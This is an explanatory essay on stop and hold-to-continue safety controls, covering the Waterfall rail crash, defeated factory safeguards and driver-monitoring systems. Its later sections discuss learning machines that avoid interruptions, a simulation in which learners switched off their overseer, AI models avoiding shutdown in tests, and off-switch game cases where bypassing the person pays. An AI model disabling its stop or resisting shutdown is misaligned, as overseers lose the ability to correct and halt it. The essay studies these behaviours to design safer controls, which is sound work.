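On the morning of 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers, a driver and a guard. About 20 seconds later it went to full power and stayed there. Roughly 70 seconds after that, it entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h, overturned and hit the wall of a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

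The Ministry's investigators found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated shortly after leaving the station, possibly because of a heart condition. A Special Commission of Inquiry concluded that he had suffered a cardiac arrest. According to Research Data Australia's summary of the Commission's findings, the weight of his legs was enough to keep the pedal in the set position after he collapsed.

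Nothing in the dead-man system had broken, and it passed its tests after the crash. The NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that the driver had deliberately defeated it, that day or on any other. He weighed about 118 kg. To test what would happen if someone that size collapsed, the investigators put three police officers of the same height and weight in a train simulator and asked them to act unconscious. In several postures, the weight of their legs kept the pedal on, and the investigators got similar results on a real train. The officers were only acting, but that is unlikely to have made their legs heavier.

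The driver could also have kept the train running by holding a twist grip on the power handle. In the simulator, an apparently unconscious person sometimes kept the grip twisted, but the investigators could not reproduce this reliably, so the grip seems to have been safer than the pedal. But the train kept running as long as either control was held, so releasing the grip would not stop it while a leg rested on the pedal. Having two controls lets a tired driver change position, but it limits the protection to that of the less safe control.

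The State Rail Authority, which ran the trains, had known about the weakness for 14 years. In November 1988, an instructor wrote to the manager of the Tangara project that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce this, and in 1991 that it would take a driver heavier than 115 kg. Letters, studies and risk assessments followed for another 12 years. The investigators could find only one change in that time. The Authority had altered the direction in which the hand grip twisted, because of the strain injuries.

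The train also had a press-to-stop control, an emergency brake that the guard in the rear car could have applied at any time. The Authority counted on guards to use it if a driver collapsed. This guard did not try to brake or to contact the driver. He told investigators that he realised something was wrong only when the train did not slow at the usual place, and by then it was too late.

The investigators give several reasons why he didn't act sooner:

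- Speeding was ordinary on that stretch. At least 37% of trains in January 2003 had exceeded the limit there, so a fast train was weak evidence of danger.
- He knew the driver and thought of him as careful.
- He was probably very tired.
- Nobody had trained him to recognise a runaway train or practise stopping one.
- Some guards were reluctant to challenge drivers, and drivers expected a guard to call them before touching the brake.

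In signal detection terms, almost everything about the guard's job raised the amount of evidence he needed before pressing. Like Mackworth's observers, he had to keep watching for an event, but most guards would never see the one they were watching for. According to Railway Gazette, two senior managers lost their jobs after the Commission's interim report, which named the guard's failure to brake as a secondary cause.

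### Asking the driver to do something

A limp leg can hold a pedal down, but it cannot lift and press again. Railways therefore moved to vigilance devices, which require a repeated action. The best known is the German Sifa, short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit. Its common form works like this:

1. The driver holds down a pedal or button.
2. At least once every 30 seconds, the driver briefly releases it and presses it again, which restarts a timer.
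3. If the timer runs out, a warning light comes on, followed a few seconds later by a sound.
4. If the driver still doesn't respond, the train brakes to a stop.

At Waterfall, a 30-second timer would have run out about halfway through the journey to the curve if the driver collapsed soon after he set full power. A study for the Special Commission concluded that a different vigilance device, which some other Sydney trains already had, would have braked the train enough to prevent the accident.

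The NSW Ministry of Transport still warns against treating such a device as a full substitute for a dead-man control. A train can reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest warning cycle, and at 117 km/h it covers almost a kilometre in 30 seconds. A dead-man pedal that works as intended brakes the train as soon as the driver lets go.

The other weakness is that responding becomes a habit. A driver who responds to a 30-second timer does so at least 120 times an hour, or about 700 times in a six-hour shift. In East Germany, serious accidents happened after drivers fell asleep but kept operating the pedal at regular intervals. These accidents are not enough to estimate how often drivers respond in their sleep, but they led the East German railway to change the device. In the 1986 version, a light came on at random times and distances, and the driver had to press a button in reply.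 A drowsy driver can't do that by rhythm alone, but after thousands of repetitions, pressing the button when the light comes on may take almost no thought.

Many newer devices are task-linked, meaning the timer also restarts whenever the driver uses the throttle, the brake or certain other controls. This spares a busy driver most of the prompts. Using these controls is also better evidence of alertness than pressing a pedal, because braking at the right place for a bend takes some understanding of where the train is.

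The Special Commission recommended that every train have at least two independent engineering defences against a driver's collapse. The state government responded that nearly all of the Sydney operator's passenger trains already met this standard through combinations of dead-man controls, vigilance devices and trainstops, which brake a train that passes a red signal. On the one class that did not, the guard was to ride with the driver until new trains arrived. The Commission also recommended automatic train protection, which can slow a speeding train whatever the driver does. ONRSR's *Status of Waterfall rail accident recommendations* (2018), a progress report by Australia's rail safety regulator, listed that recommendation as still open 15 years after the crash.

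### How often workers defeat safeguards

The Waterfall investigators also looked for signs that other drivers had deliberately defeated the pedal, and found telltale wear marks in all 29 Tangara cars they sampled at random. They thought drivers had made most of the marks, though maintenance staff may have made some. Like the three-position switch on a robot pendant, the pedal was off when fully released or fully pressed, but this did not prevent it from being defeated.

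Factory workers defeat safeguards too. In the first large study of this, HVBG's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006), German accident insurers found that workers had bypassed more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The insurers repeated the study between 2020 and 2022 with 839 people, most of them safety professionals. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* gives the participants' average estimates.

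| Companies | Machines with a defeated safeguard | Permanently defeated |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.2% | 10.0% |
| Superiors tolerate it, at least sometimes | 33% | 10.9% |
| Superiors do not tolerate it | 22.9% | 5.7% |

It is hard to tell whether the problem has shrunk since 2006. In the newer survey, 57% of respondents thought it had over the previous decade, but their estimate for the wood and metal industries was 39.6% of machines, no lower than the earlier figure for metalworking. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the first study counted safeguards and the second counted machines. The newer estimates also come from people who answered a questionnaire at trade fairs, in journals or on social media, who may care about the subject more than most.

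About a quarter of those surveyed knew of an accident caused by a defeated safeguard at a company they worked for or supervised. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts the number of such injuries in Germany at about 10,000 a year, some of them fatal. In DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021), experts attribute just over a quarter of all machine accidents to defeated safeguards. Most people who work on a machine with a defeated safeguard know about it, but few of them feel at greater risk.

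A rough calculation suggests why workers may conclude that a defeated safeguard was never needed. If defeated safeguards cause 25 of every 100 accidents and the other 75 are spread evenly over all machines, the 27.2% of machines with a defeated safeguard have about 45 accidents (25 + 20) and the remaining 72.8% have about 55. A machine with a defeated safeguard is then a little over twice as dangerous as one whose safeguard works. A worker whose chance of an accident rises from 1 in 200 a year to 1 in 90 will still probably go 30 years without one.

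### Why they do it

Workers mostly defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work. Asked which tasks most often involved defeating a safeguard, 63% of the people in the newer survey named finding and clearing faults, 52% setting up the machine and 51% repairs. In these jobs, the worker needs to see the machine move and often has to stand close to it. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) blames most cases on safeguards that don't suit the way people use the machine and that workers come to see as harassment.

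Manufacturers can reduce the temptation by providing a safe way to do these tasks, which on a robot is usually the manual mode with its enabling switch. A held switch can therefore make workers less likely to disable the gate, because it gives them a permitted way to watch the robot at slow speed. This benefit is smaller if the manual mode is too slow or the switch is tiring to hold.

The survey's closest category to enabling switches is "protective devices", which includes light barriers, pressure-sensitive mats and controls that a worker must hold with both hands. 15% of respondents said that workers defeated these frequently or permanently, compared with 45% for movable guards such as interlocked gates. DGUV attributes the difference to workers finding protective devices less of a hindrance. The lower figure is mildly encouraging for held controls, but it could mostly reflect the light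 barriers and mats, which workers don't have to hold.

Managers have a large influence on whether workers defeat safeguards. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the defeat, and only 17% could rule it out. Pressure to keep production going gives superiors a reason to ignore it. Defeat is less common in companies that don't tolerate it, though this may be partly because those companies buy better machines. One respondent in five had seen the manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard, usually during installation or testing, which sets a poor example for the machine's users.

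The most popular remedy, chosen by 72% of respondents, was a smarter safeguard, such as a camera that can distinguish a person from a machine part or a control system that detects when a safeguard has been defeated. A clear commitment from management came next, at 67%. Fewer chose safeguards that are easier to use (42%) or machines that need less maintenance (29%), although these come closest to removing the reasons the survey found for defeating safeguards.

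### What a switch has to resist

The DGUV Test rules for enabling switches define defeat as disabling or bypassing the switch so that the machine runs without the safety features it needs. They require manufacturers to guard against simple and predictable ways of defeating the switch, which covers anything a worker could do by hand or with an everyday object.

The rules suggest two kinds of protection. The maker can recess the button or put a collar round it, so that a hand can press it but other things can't easily hold it down. The machine's controller can also limit how long a single press remains valid or require a fresh press for each new test cycle. This second kind works much like a vigilance device, since it requires the worker to make a change that a fixed object can't.

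These requirements are looser than the ones for durability and switching speed, which set exact figures. Testers check a switch's resistance to defeat by inspecting a prototype and trying it out. The rules also make allowance for comfort, which limits what a maker can do. A deeply recessed button is harder to defeat, but it is also harder to hold all day, and a sore finger gives a worker another reason to defeat it. The maker must still provide adequate protection and use the manual to remind the machine builder that the electrical standard for machines also requires measures against defeat.

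A time limit has a similar drawback. If permission expires every minute, a forgotten or jammed switch can't keep the robot running for long. But the robot can also stop in the middle of a delicate movement even though a worker is watching it closely, and every needless stop gives workers another reason to defeat the switch.

### Drivers who learn the reminder

Carmakers face the same problem as the railways, but their drivers have had much less training. Many partly automated cars remind drivers to hold the wheel if they don't detect hands on it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people responded to these reminders during their first four weeks with a Tesla Model 3.

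At the time, the car's only measure of attention was small turning forces on the steering wheel. When it detected none, it showed an icon and a flashing light. If the driver ignored these, the warnings became louder and more prominent, and finally the car slowed down and disabled automated steering for the rest of the trip. The participants drove about 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 reminders.

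| Measure | First week | Fourth week |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

By the fourth week, drivers were setting off more reminders but responding before they escalated. Around the time of a reminder, they also spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more. Once a reminder ended, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner than they had at first. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people had learned how long they could do something else before the car alerted them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

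The study had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. The researchers coded behaviour only around the reminders, not on the long stretches in between. The car locked drivers out nine times in the first week and once in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this apparent success for strict consequences may largely reflect one person's change of habits.

The results still show that a reminder can change what people do. But the sensor measured force on the wheel, and drivers learned to apply it. About half of the first-stage reminders appeared while the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and drivers can only have learned from these that the reminder had little to do with their attention.

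The design of the steering may also help. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers whose cars let them steer along with the automation were more willing to take an active role in difficult situations than drivers whose systems switched off when they tried to steer. People are more likely to take over when doing so has no penalty, and the same is probably true of using a pause button on a robot.

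### New rules for hands and eyes

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force in the European Union, governs the approval of cars with these systems. International rules have long required steering assistance to prompt drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, escalate the warnings if they don't, and eventually switch off, according to a University of Leeds report for the British Department for Transport.

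Regulators are now moving from checking drivers' hands to monitoring their eyes. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes that would allow hands-off driving on motorways and let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from a European road safety group, calls the technology risky. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, record that the working party sent the draft to the UN's world forum for vehicle rules. Norway welcomed the stronger driver monitoring but had reservations about the rest, because it might bring these cars too close to fully automated ones.

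A further proposal, from April 2026, would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under proposed amendments on the same site, a driver would have to look at the road for at least 200 milliseconds to count as having looked back at it. A camera can register a glance that short, but a person can hardly work out what the traffic is doing in that time. Drivers who learned to nudge the wheel to satisfy a hands-on check could presumably learn to glance up to satisfy this one.

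GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) reports that the world forum has also adopted a separate regulation on systems that detect drowsiness and warn the driver. These warnings leave the tired driver to decide whether to stop. The European Commission's *In-vehicle detection and warning devices* describes one older study of night driving in which drivers generally ignored the fatigue warnings, and those who stopped for half an hour were only slightly less tired afterwards.

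### Whether checking the person works better

Periodic confirmation and monitoring both detect some lapses that the two simple designs miss. The next table assumes that all the devices work as intended, that nobody has defeated them and that the person is alone.

| What happens to the person | Held switch stops the machine | Stop button stops it | Periodic confirmation stops it | Eye monitoring stops it |
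|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses and lets go | At once | No | After the interval runs out | Yes, if the eyes close or turn away |
| Collapses with their weight on the control | No | No | After the interval runs out | Yes, if the eyes close or turn away |
| Dozes but answers by habit | No | No | No | Yes, if the eyes close |
| Looks at a phone | No | No | Only if they miss the prompt | Yes |
| Watches the machine while thinking of something else | No | No | Only if they miss the prompt | No |

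With periodic confirmation, a machine can keep moving for a whole interval after a collapse, plus the time taken by the warnings. A train on a clear track can usually run safely for 30 seconds, but a robot arm bending a knee at 5 degrees a second would turn the joint 150 degrees in that time, which is more than a knee can bend. To limit the overrun to 5 degrees, the therapist would have to confirm every second, or 3,600 times an hour. For machines that touch people, confirmation is therefore useful only in addition to a held switch. The switch stops the arm quickly in most collapses, and an occasional request to release and press it again detects those in which the hand or foot keeps the switch pressed.

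In the model of the lapse, this addition raises r, the share of lapses in which the control stops the machine. If lapses are long compared with the interval, raising r from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first worked case increases the benefit of holding from about 0.01 to 0.09 a minute. The confirmations are worthwhile as long as the loss they cause each minute is less than this difference, 8% of what the machine produces in a good minute.

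Monitoring can respond faster, and it is the only one of these methods that detects a person looking the wrong way. Its main problem is false alarms. At 60 miles an hour, the Tesla drivers were getting about 20 first-stage reminders an hour by the fourth week, many of them while they had a hand on the wheel. An icon on a screen is a minor annoyance, but if each reminder stopped a robot arm mid-treatment, the therapist would soon want to switch the monitor off.

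Eye tracking should be more accurate than a force sensor, but the eyes aren't always visible. Trained staff who reviewed video from the Tesla study could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the first-stage reminders, for reasons such as darkness or sunglasses. A purpose-built system would use better cameras, but it would still need a rule for whether to stop the machine or let it run when it can't detect the eyes.

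A designer can soften that choice by slowing the machine before stopping it. If the monitor loses track of the therapist's eyes, the knee arm could drop to a fifth of its speed and stop only if the monitor doesn't find them again within a few seconds. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay, which gives people little reason to defeat the monitor. Releasing the switch would still stop the arm at once. This combination should do better than either simple design wherever slowing down is safe. It would still not detect a therapist who holds the switch, answers the prompts and looks at the knee while thinking about something else.

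## What changes when the machine learns

Workers defeat safety controls that get in the way of their work, and training can push a machine towards doing the same. In reinforcement learning, the software tries things out and receives a number, called a reward, after each step. A training algorithm adjusts the software to collect more reward in total. If a stop ends the run, it also ends the reward, so the algorithm favours behaviour that makes stops rarer, even if nobody programmed the software to avoid them.

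Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a real car this way on a 250-metre stretch of road. The car earned reward for forward speed until the safety driver took over, so its total reward depended on how far it got. It learned to follow the lane within a few runs. The software could set only the steering and the speed, so it could do little to postpone a takeover except drive better.

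A machine can have a strong incentive to avoid being stopped. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step until someone stops it, and the chance of a stop is the same at every step. The expected length of the run is 1 divided by that chance, so the run lasts 10 steps on average if the chance is 0.1 and 50 if it is 0.02. Lowering the chance from 0.1 to 0.02 therefore earns the machine 40 extra points on average, whether the stop comes from a press or a release. A therapist might stop the knee-bending arm less often because it has become gentler, or because it now makes its roughest movements while the therapist is looking elsewhere, and the arm earns the same reward either way.

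### What each control rewards

The two designs respond differently when the person's signal stops arriving. Suppose a session lasts 200 steps unless someone ends it early. Under press-to-stop, a machine that blocked the signal would raise its expected reward from about 10 to 200. Under hold-to-continue, blocking the signal would stop the machine at once, so to reach 200 it would have to keep the permission signal going without the person.

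| What the machine's behaviour causes | Press-to-stop | Hold-to-continue |
|---|---|---|
| The person's signal no longer gets through | Longer run | Immediate stop |
| A false permission signal reaches the motors | No effect | Longer run |
| The person looks away | Longer run | Longer run, unless the hand lets go |
| The person sees nothing to object to | Longer run | Longer run |

A hold-to-continue control removes the reward for blocking the person's signal, because the machine stops when the signal is lost. This matters most while a machine is learning by trial and error, since it can find a way to block a signal by accident. The robot trash barrel that kept driving after it left Wi-Fi range was not learning, but if it had been, with a reward for every metre driven, training would have favoured leaving Wi-Fi range. A machine could still get around a hold-to-continue control by imitating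 a held switch, but that takes a much more specific signal, which it is less likely to produce by accident.

Both designs still reward the machine for keeping the person content. Bending a stiff knee can hurt, and a therapist may let go when the patient winces. An arm that learned to avoid this might bend the knee too little to do any good. With hold-to-continue, the therapist may also let go because of a tired hand. The algorithm would count that as a stop and penalize whatever the arm was doing.

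*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulation in which a learner could disable its overseer and then collect reward without interruption. In the versions where the overseer stopped the learner, all five training runs produced learners that frequently switched the overseer off. This almost never happened in the versions where the overseer corrected the learner instead. The loss of reward seems to have mattered more than the supervision. Some current AI models have also acted to avoid shutdown in tests, but Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers this evidence too limited to show that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

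### Learning rules that ignore a stop

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, looked for ways to train a machine without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut down the outdoor robot and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The interruptions have changed which job gives the higher average reward, even though the robot has not tampered with anything.

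They call a machine safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns in the long run to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the machine's own action. When a therapist halts the arm, for example, the software records "brake" as the action it took. Whether the stop then affects learning depends on how the algorithm estimates the value of the step before it. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move their estimates towards different targets:

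Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose further bending is worth 8 and braking is worth 2, and the therapist forces the arm to brake. Q-learning uses the 8, as if the therapist had not intervened. Sarsa uses the 2, so it lowers its estimate of the step that led to the stop. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, uses the value of the action the software would have chosen without the intervention.

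"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Its counterexample has a discount factor of γ = 0.5 and two routes. The first gives a reward of 1 per step but passes through a place where someone may interrupt the machine. The second gives 0.9 per step and has no interruptions. If no one interrupts the machine, the routes are worth 2 and 1.8. If at least half of the visits to that place end in an interruption, the first route is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the second.

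The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations and a machine that keeps trying every action in each of them forever. A robot that learns from camera images hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice. Under the proof, the machine may also ignore some interruptions so that it explores enough, but the share it may ignore must shrink over time. Under one permitted schedule, it may ignore up to 1 in 10 after 100 visits to a situation, and up to 1 in 100 after 10,000 visits. That would be unacceptable for a robot arm attached to a patient. A stop that always works is the right choice there, even if the theorem then no longer applies to the robot.

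Even Q-learning learns that stops reduce its reward if engineers record a stop as the end of the run, because there is then no next action to value. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning at the moment of the stop does not fully solve this, because ending the trial still limits the total reward.

The difference between the algorithms depends on which action each one assumes will come next. Researchers first explained it by whether an algorithm learns the value of the behaviour it is following, as Sarsa does, or of the best behaviour available, as Q-learning does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, uses this earlier explanation, but *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that it does not hold in general.

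| What the training method uses | Example | Reward for avoiding overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Only the total reward received | Evolution strategies | Yes |
| The best next action | Q-learning | No |
| The next action the software chose | One version of Sarsa | No |
| The next action that really happened | Another version of Sarsa | Yes |

A machine can avoid overrides by changing its surroundings, for instance by hiding from the overseer or disabling the off switch. Training methods that use only the total reward can also shape the software itself to look harmless to someone inspecting it.

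Langlois and Everitt note that a machine whose training ignores overrides also fails to learn from damage to itself that changes how it moves. Similarly, a robotic arm that learns nothing from the therapist's stops may try the same painful movement at the next session, unless something else in its training marks that movement as bad.

Another approach is to change the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that designers can rebuild any goal of a certain basic kind so that the machine accepts both interruptions and changes to the goal. The rebuilt goal does not reduce performance, under a condition that makes the comparison with the original goal fair. The proof covers the best possible behaviour for the new goal, which a trained robot may not achieve.

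### The off-switch game

A stop can also be useful information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyse a robot that aims to benefit a person but is uncertain what the person values. The robot can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

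Suppose the knee arm could bend a little further. It estimates a 70% chance that this would help the patient (a value of 4 to them) and a 30% chance that it would harm them (a value of −6).

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 | 1.0 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer to someone who always judges correctly | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 | 2.8 |

Deferring is worth 1.8 more than acting, because the person prevents the harmful cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if its estimate allows for both help and harm. A machine that earns a point per step gets no such benefit, because the person's judgement is irrelevant to what it maximises.

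Human error weakens the result. If the person misjudges helpful and harmful movements at the same rate, then the more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it takes before bypassing the person becomes the better choice.

| Robot's estimated chance that the movement helps | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
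| 70% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7% |
| 99% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Their own model of error is gentler than the one in the table, since people in it make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they find that

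gain from deferring = σ² × k − |μ| × c

where k measures how closely the person's decisions follow the true value of the action, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Designers can't simply make the robot very unsure to increase the gain, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any estimate and any pattern of human error.

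The game assumes that the person always answers. If the person sometimes lapses, the choice between the two controls matters again, because a movement proposed during a lapse goes ahead under press-to-stop but not under hold-to-continue. For example, if the person judges perfectly when attending but lapses one time in ten, a tenth of the proposed movements go ahead unjudged under press-to-stop, and a tenth are blocked unjudged under hold-to-continue.

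| Robot's estimated chance that the movement helps | Act at once | Defer, press-to-stop | Defer, hold-to-continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.00 | 2.62 | 2.52 |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.77 | 3.42 |

The more confident robot estimates that it would gain from bypassing the held switch but not from bypassing the button. This counts against hold-to-continue, because needless stops give even a robot designed to help the patient a reason to bypass the control. But the robot's estimate may be wrong. If the movement really helps half the time, letting it go ahead during a lapse leaves the patient worse off by 1 on average, and the overconfident robot still has a reason to bypass the switch when the patient needs it.

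Later work gives other reasons why a robot might not defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine's best choice can be to bypass even a perfectly rational person who shares its goal, if each knows something the other doesn't. In the paper's example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer is running the old or the new system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code suits. The two systems are equally likely, and so are the two kinds of code.

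| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average rises to 1.75. Similarly, the knee arm measures forces that the therapist can't feel, while the therapist can see the patient's face. Garber and colleagues prove that telling the person more sometimes makes the machine defer less.

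*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning what people want, or might doubt that it would learn their real preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the setting to many steps. In that model, learned rewards give the machine a reason to defer even without built-in uncertainty about the person.

A machine that treats its goal as settled falls outside Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main argument. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that machines usually do this. Thorstad discusses a theorem about such machines by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, a machine that expects a better outcome from staying on will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. One assumption is that the machine decides whether to tamper with the button based only on the consequences. Designers could try to make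 that assumption false, for instance by penalising the tampering itself.

### Robots trained on people's interventions

Many robotics researchers train machines to avoid interventions. For *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) had a person follow a small pavement robot and take control when it hit something or strayed into a street or driveway. They recorded 1,926 takeovers in 17.4 km, about one every 9 metres. The robot learned to predict which movements led to a takeover and avoided those movements. It navigated better than robots trained with two other methods. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler signal on a real robot arm: a reward of −1 for the step before an intervention and 0 for every other step.

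These methods work if people intervene for the right reasons and the robot can prevent interventions only by doing the job better. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people intervene by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The participants tended to take over when progress stalled, and their corrections were often worse than what a fully trained robot would have done. A robot arm that bends people's knees could therefore learn to move too fast if it is trained to avoid interventions.

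Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the corrective actions people take. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit part of that bonus to the mistakes that led to the correction, and the robot would learn to provoke interventions. To prevent this, they keep a separate value estimate that leaves out the bonus.

In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), Yin, Zhang and colleagues trained a robot hand while an operator stood by to take over with a foot pedal. Their software predicts takeovers and steers the hand away from them. It keeps this prediction separate from its estimate of how well the task is going, so that one operator's habits don't become part of the goal. On a drawer-opening task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps towards the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the prediction. With the pedal disabled, the hand succeeded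 in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for the other method. Fewer takeovers therefore seem to reflect fewer mistakes, although each result comes from a single operator and a single training run.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cut human intervention much further, to 0.77% across five tasks, compared with 54% for an established method. Its software chooses only between the learned behaviour and two automatic helpers, so it has no control over whether a person may step in. But a person who almost never has to intervene may stop watching closely.

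These physical robots learned to avoid interventions, but none had a command for disabling the person's control. The mother-child simulation shows that a learner may disable its overseer if it has the means. The claims that a physical robot would learn to tamper with its own stop, and that hold-to-continue would make this less likely, are inferences from these two findings.

### A stop the software cannot reach

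Engineers can put the stop where the learned software can't influence it, without waiting for that experiment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the part of the system where an AI agent reasons, so the agent can't tamper with them.

On the knee arm, the held switch would connect to a separate safety controller that switches the motors' power on and off. The learned software could send movement commands and detect that the arm had stopped, but it would have no connection for changing the controller's settings. The permission signal would have to come from the switch, because a signal sent to the watchdog by the computer running the learned software would show only that the computer was on.

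Over a radio link, the switch can digitally sign and number each message so that other software cannot forge messages or replay old ones. This suits hold-to-continue controls particularly well, because a false permission to continue could do harm. On a press-to-stop machine, the watchdog's signal needs the same protection, because a forged signal could hide a lost connection.

Electrical separation doesn't prevent a robot arm from pushing the pendant off a table or pressing the switch against the patient's chair. The switch should be out of the arm's reach, or the safety controller should limit where the arm can go.

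Engineers also have to decide what the training algorithm learns from a stop. Kendall and colleagues' system could discard a run when the safety driver took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as other drivers wanting to use the road. But discarding every stopped run would be a mistake. Suppose the therapist stops four of the arm's ten attempts at a fast bend. If those four runs are discarded, the training data will show no stops for the fast bend. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted runs can bias learning.

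It is safer to keep the run but value the interrupted step as if the software's own choice had gone ahead, as Safe Sarsa does. A separate penalty can then cover harm, such as excessive force or a movement that a clinician later judges too rough. If the penalty applies whether or not anyone stopped the arm, the software cannot avoid it by preventing the therapist from stopping the arm. But sensors can miss pain, and the therapist's release of the control may be the only record of it. Clinicians would therefore also have to review some sessions that nobody stopped, or the software could still avoid penalties by preventing stops.

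Manufacturers can also switch off learning before the arm treats anyone. The arm then can't learn new ways to avoid being stopped while it treats patients, but it keeps whatever it learned in training. If it learned to bend knees so gently that nobody gets upset, the safety circuit won't detect this, because the therapist has no reason to let go of the control. A clinic could look for this problem by checking whether patients who rarely need a stop are also regaining less movement than expected.

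## When stopping is itself dangerous

A safety controller can stop the knee-bending arm by cutting power to its motors, because the arm has a fixed base and brakes that hold its joints. A walking robot stays upright only while its motors keep making small corrections, so cutting their power makes it fall. Letting go of a switch or pressing a button on such a robot can cause the injury that the control is meant to prevent.

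### A robot that falls when it loses power

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, uses data on more than 160 humanoid robot models. The average robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, and nearly all have hard shells. After a serious failure, a robot that size could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it.

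If a stiff pole of that height toppled, its top would hit the floor at about 7 m/s, nearly 28 times the speed limit for teaching a robot arm. A robot that buckled at the knees would hit the floor more slowly.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, with a safety controller outside the robot. Stopping a machine when it loses its signal is normally the cautious choice, but if Digit lost communication with the controller, stopping would make it fall.

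Agility then put a safety controller on the robot and added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. A category 1 stop ends by cutting the power, so a humanoid first has to reach a pose it can hold without power, such as sitting. A category 2 stop would leave the robot standing, but it might still have to take a step if somebody bumped into it.

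Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety controller provides functions at performance level d, ISO's default grade for protective stops. But Prather and Keller point out that such grades, which measure failures per hour, aren't suited to assessing balance. A robot can fall even when every part is working, for example because the floor is slippery or someone pushes it. So a high grade for the stop command doesn't show how often the robot will get down safely.

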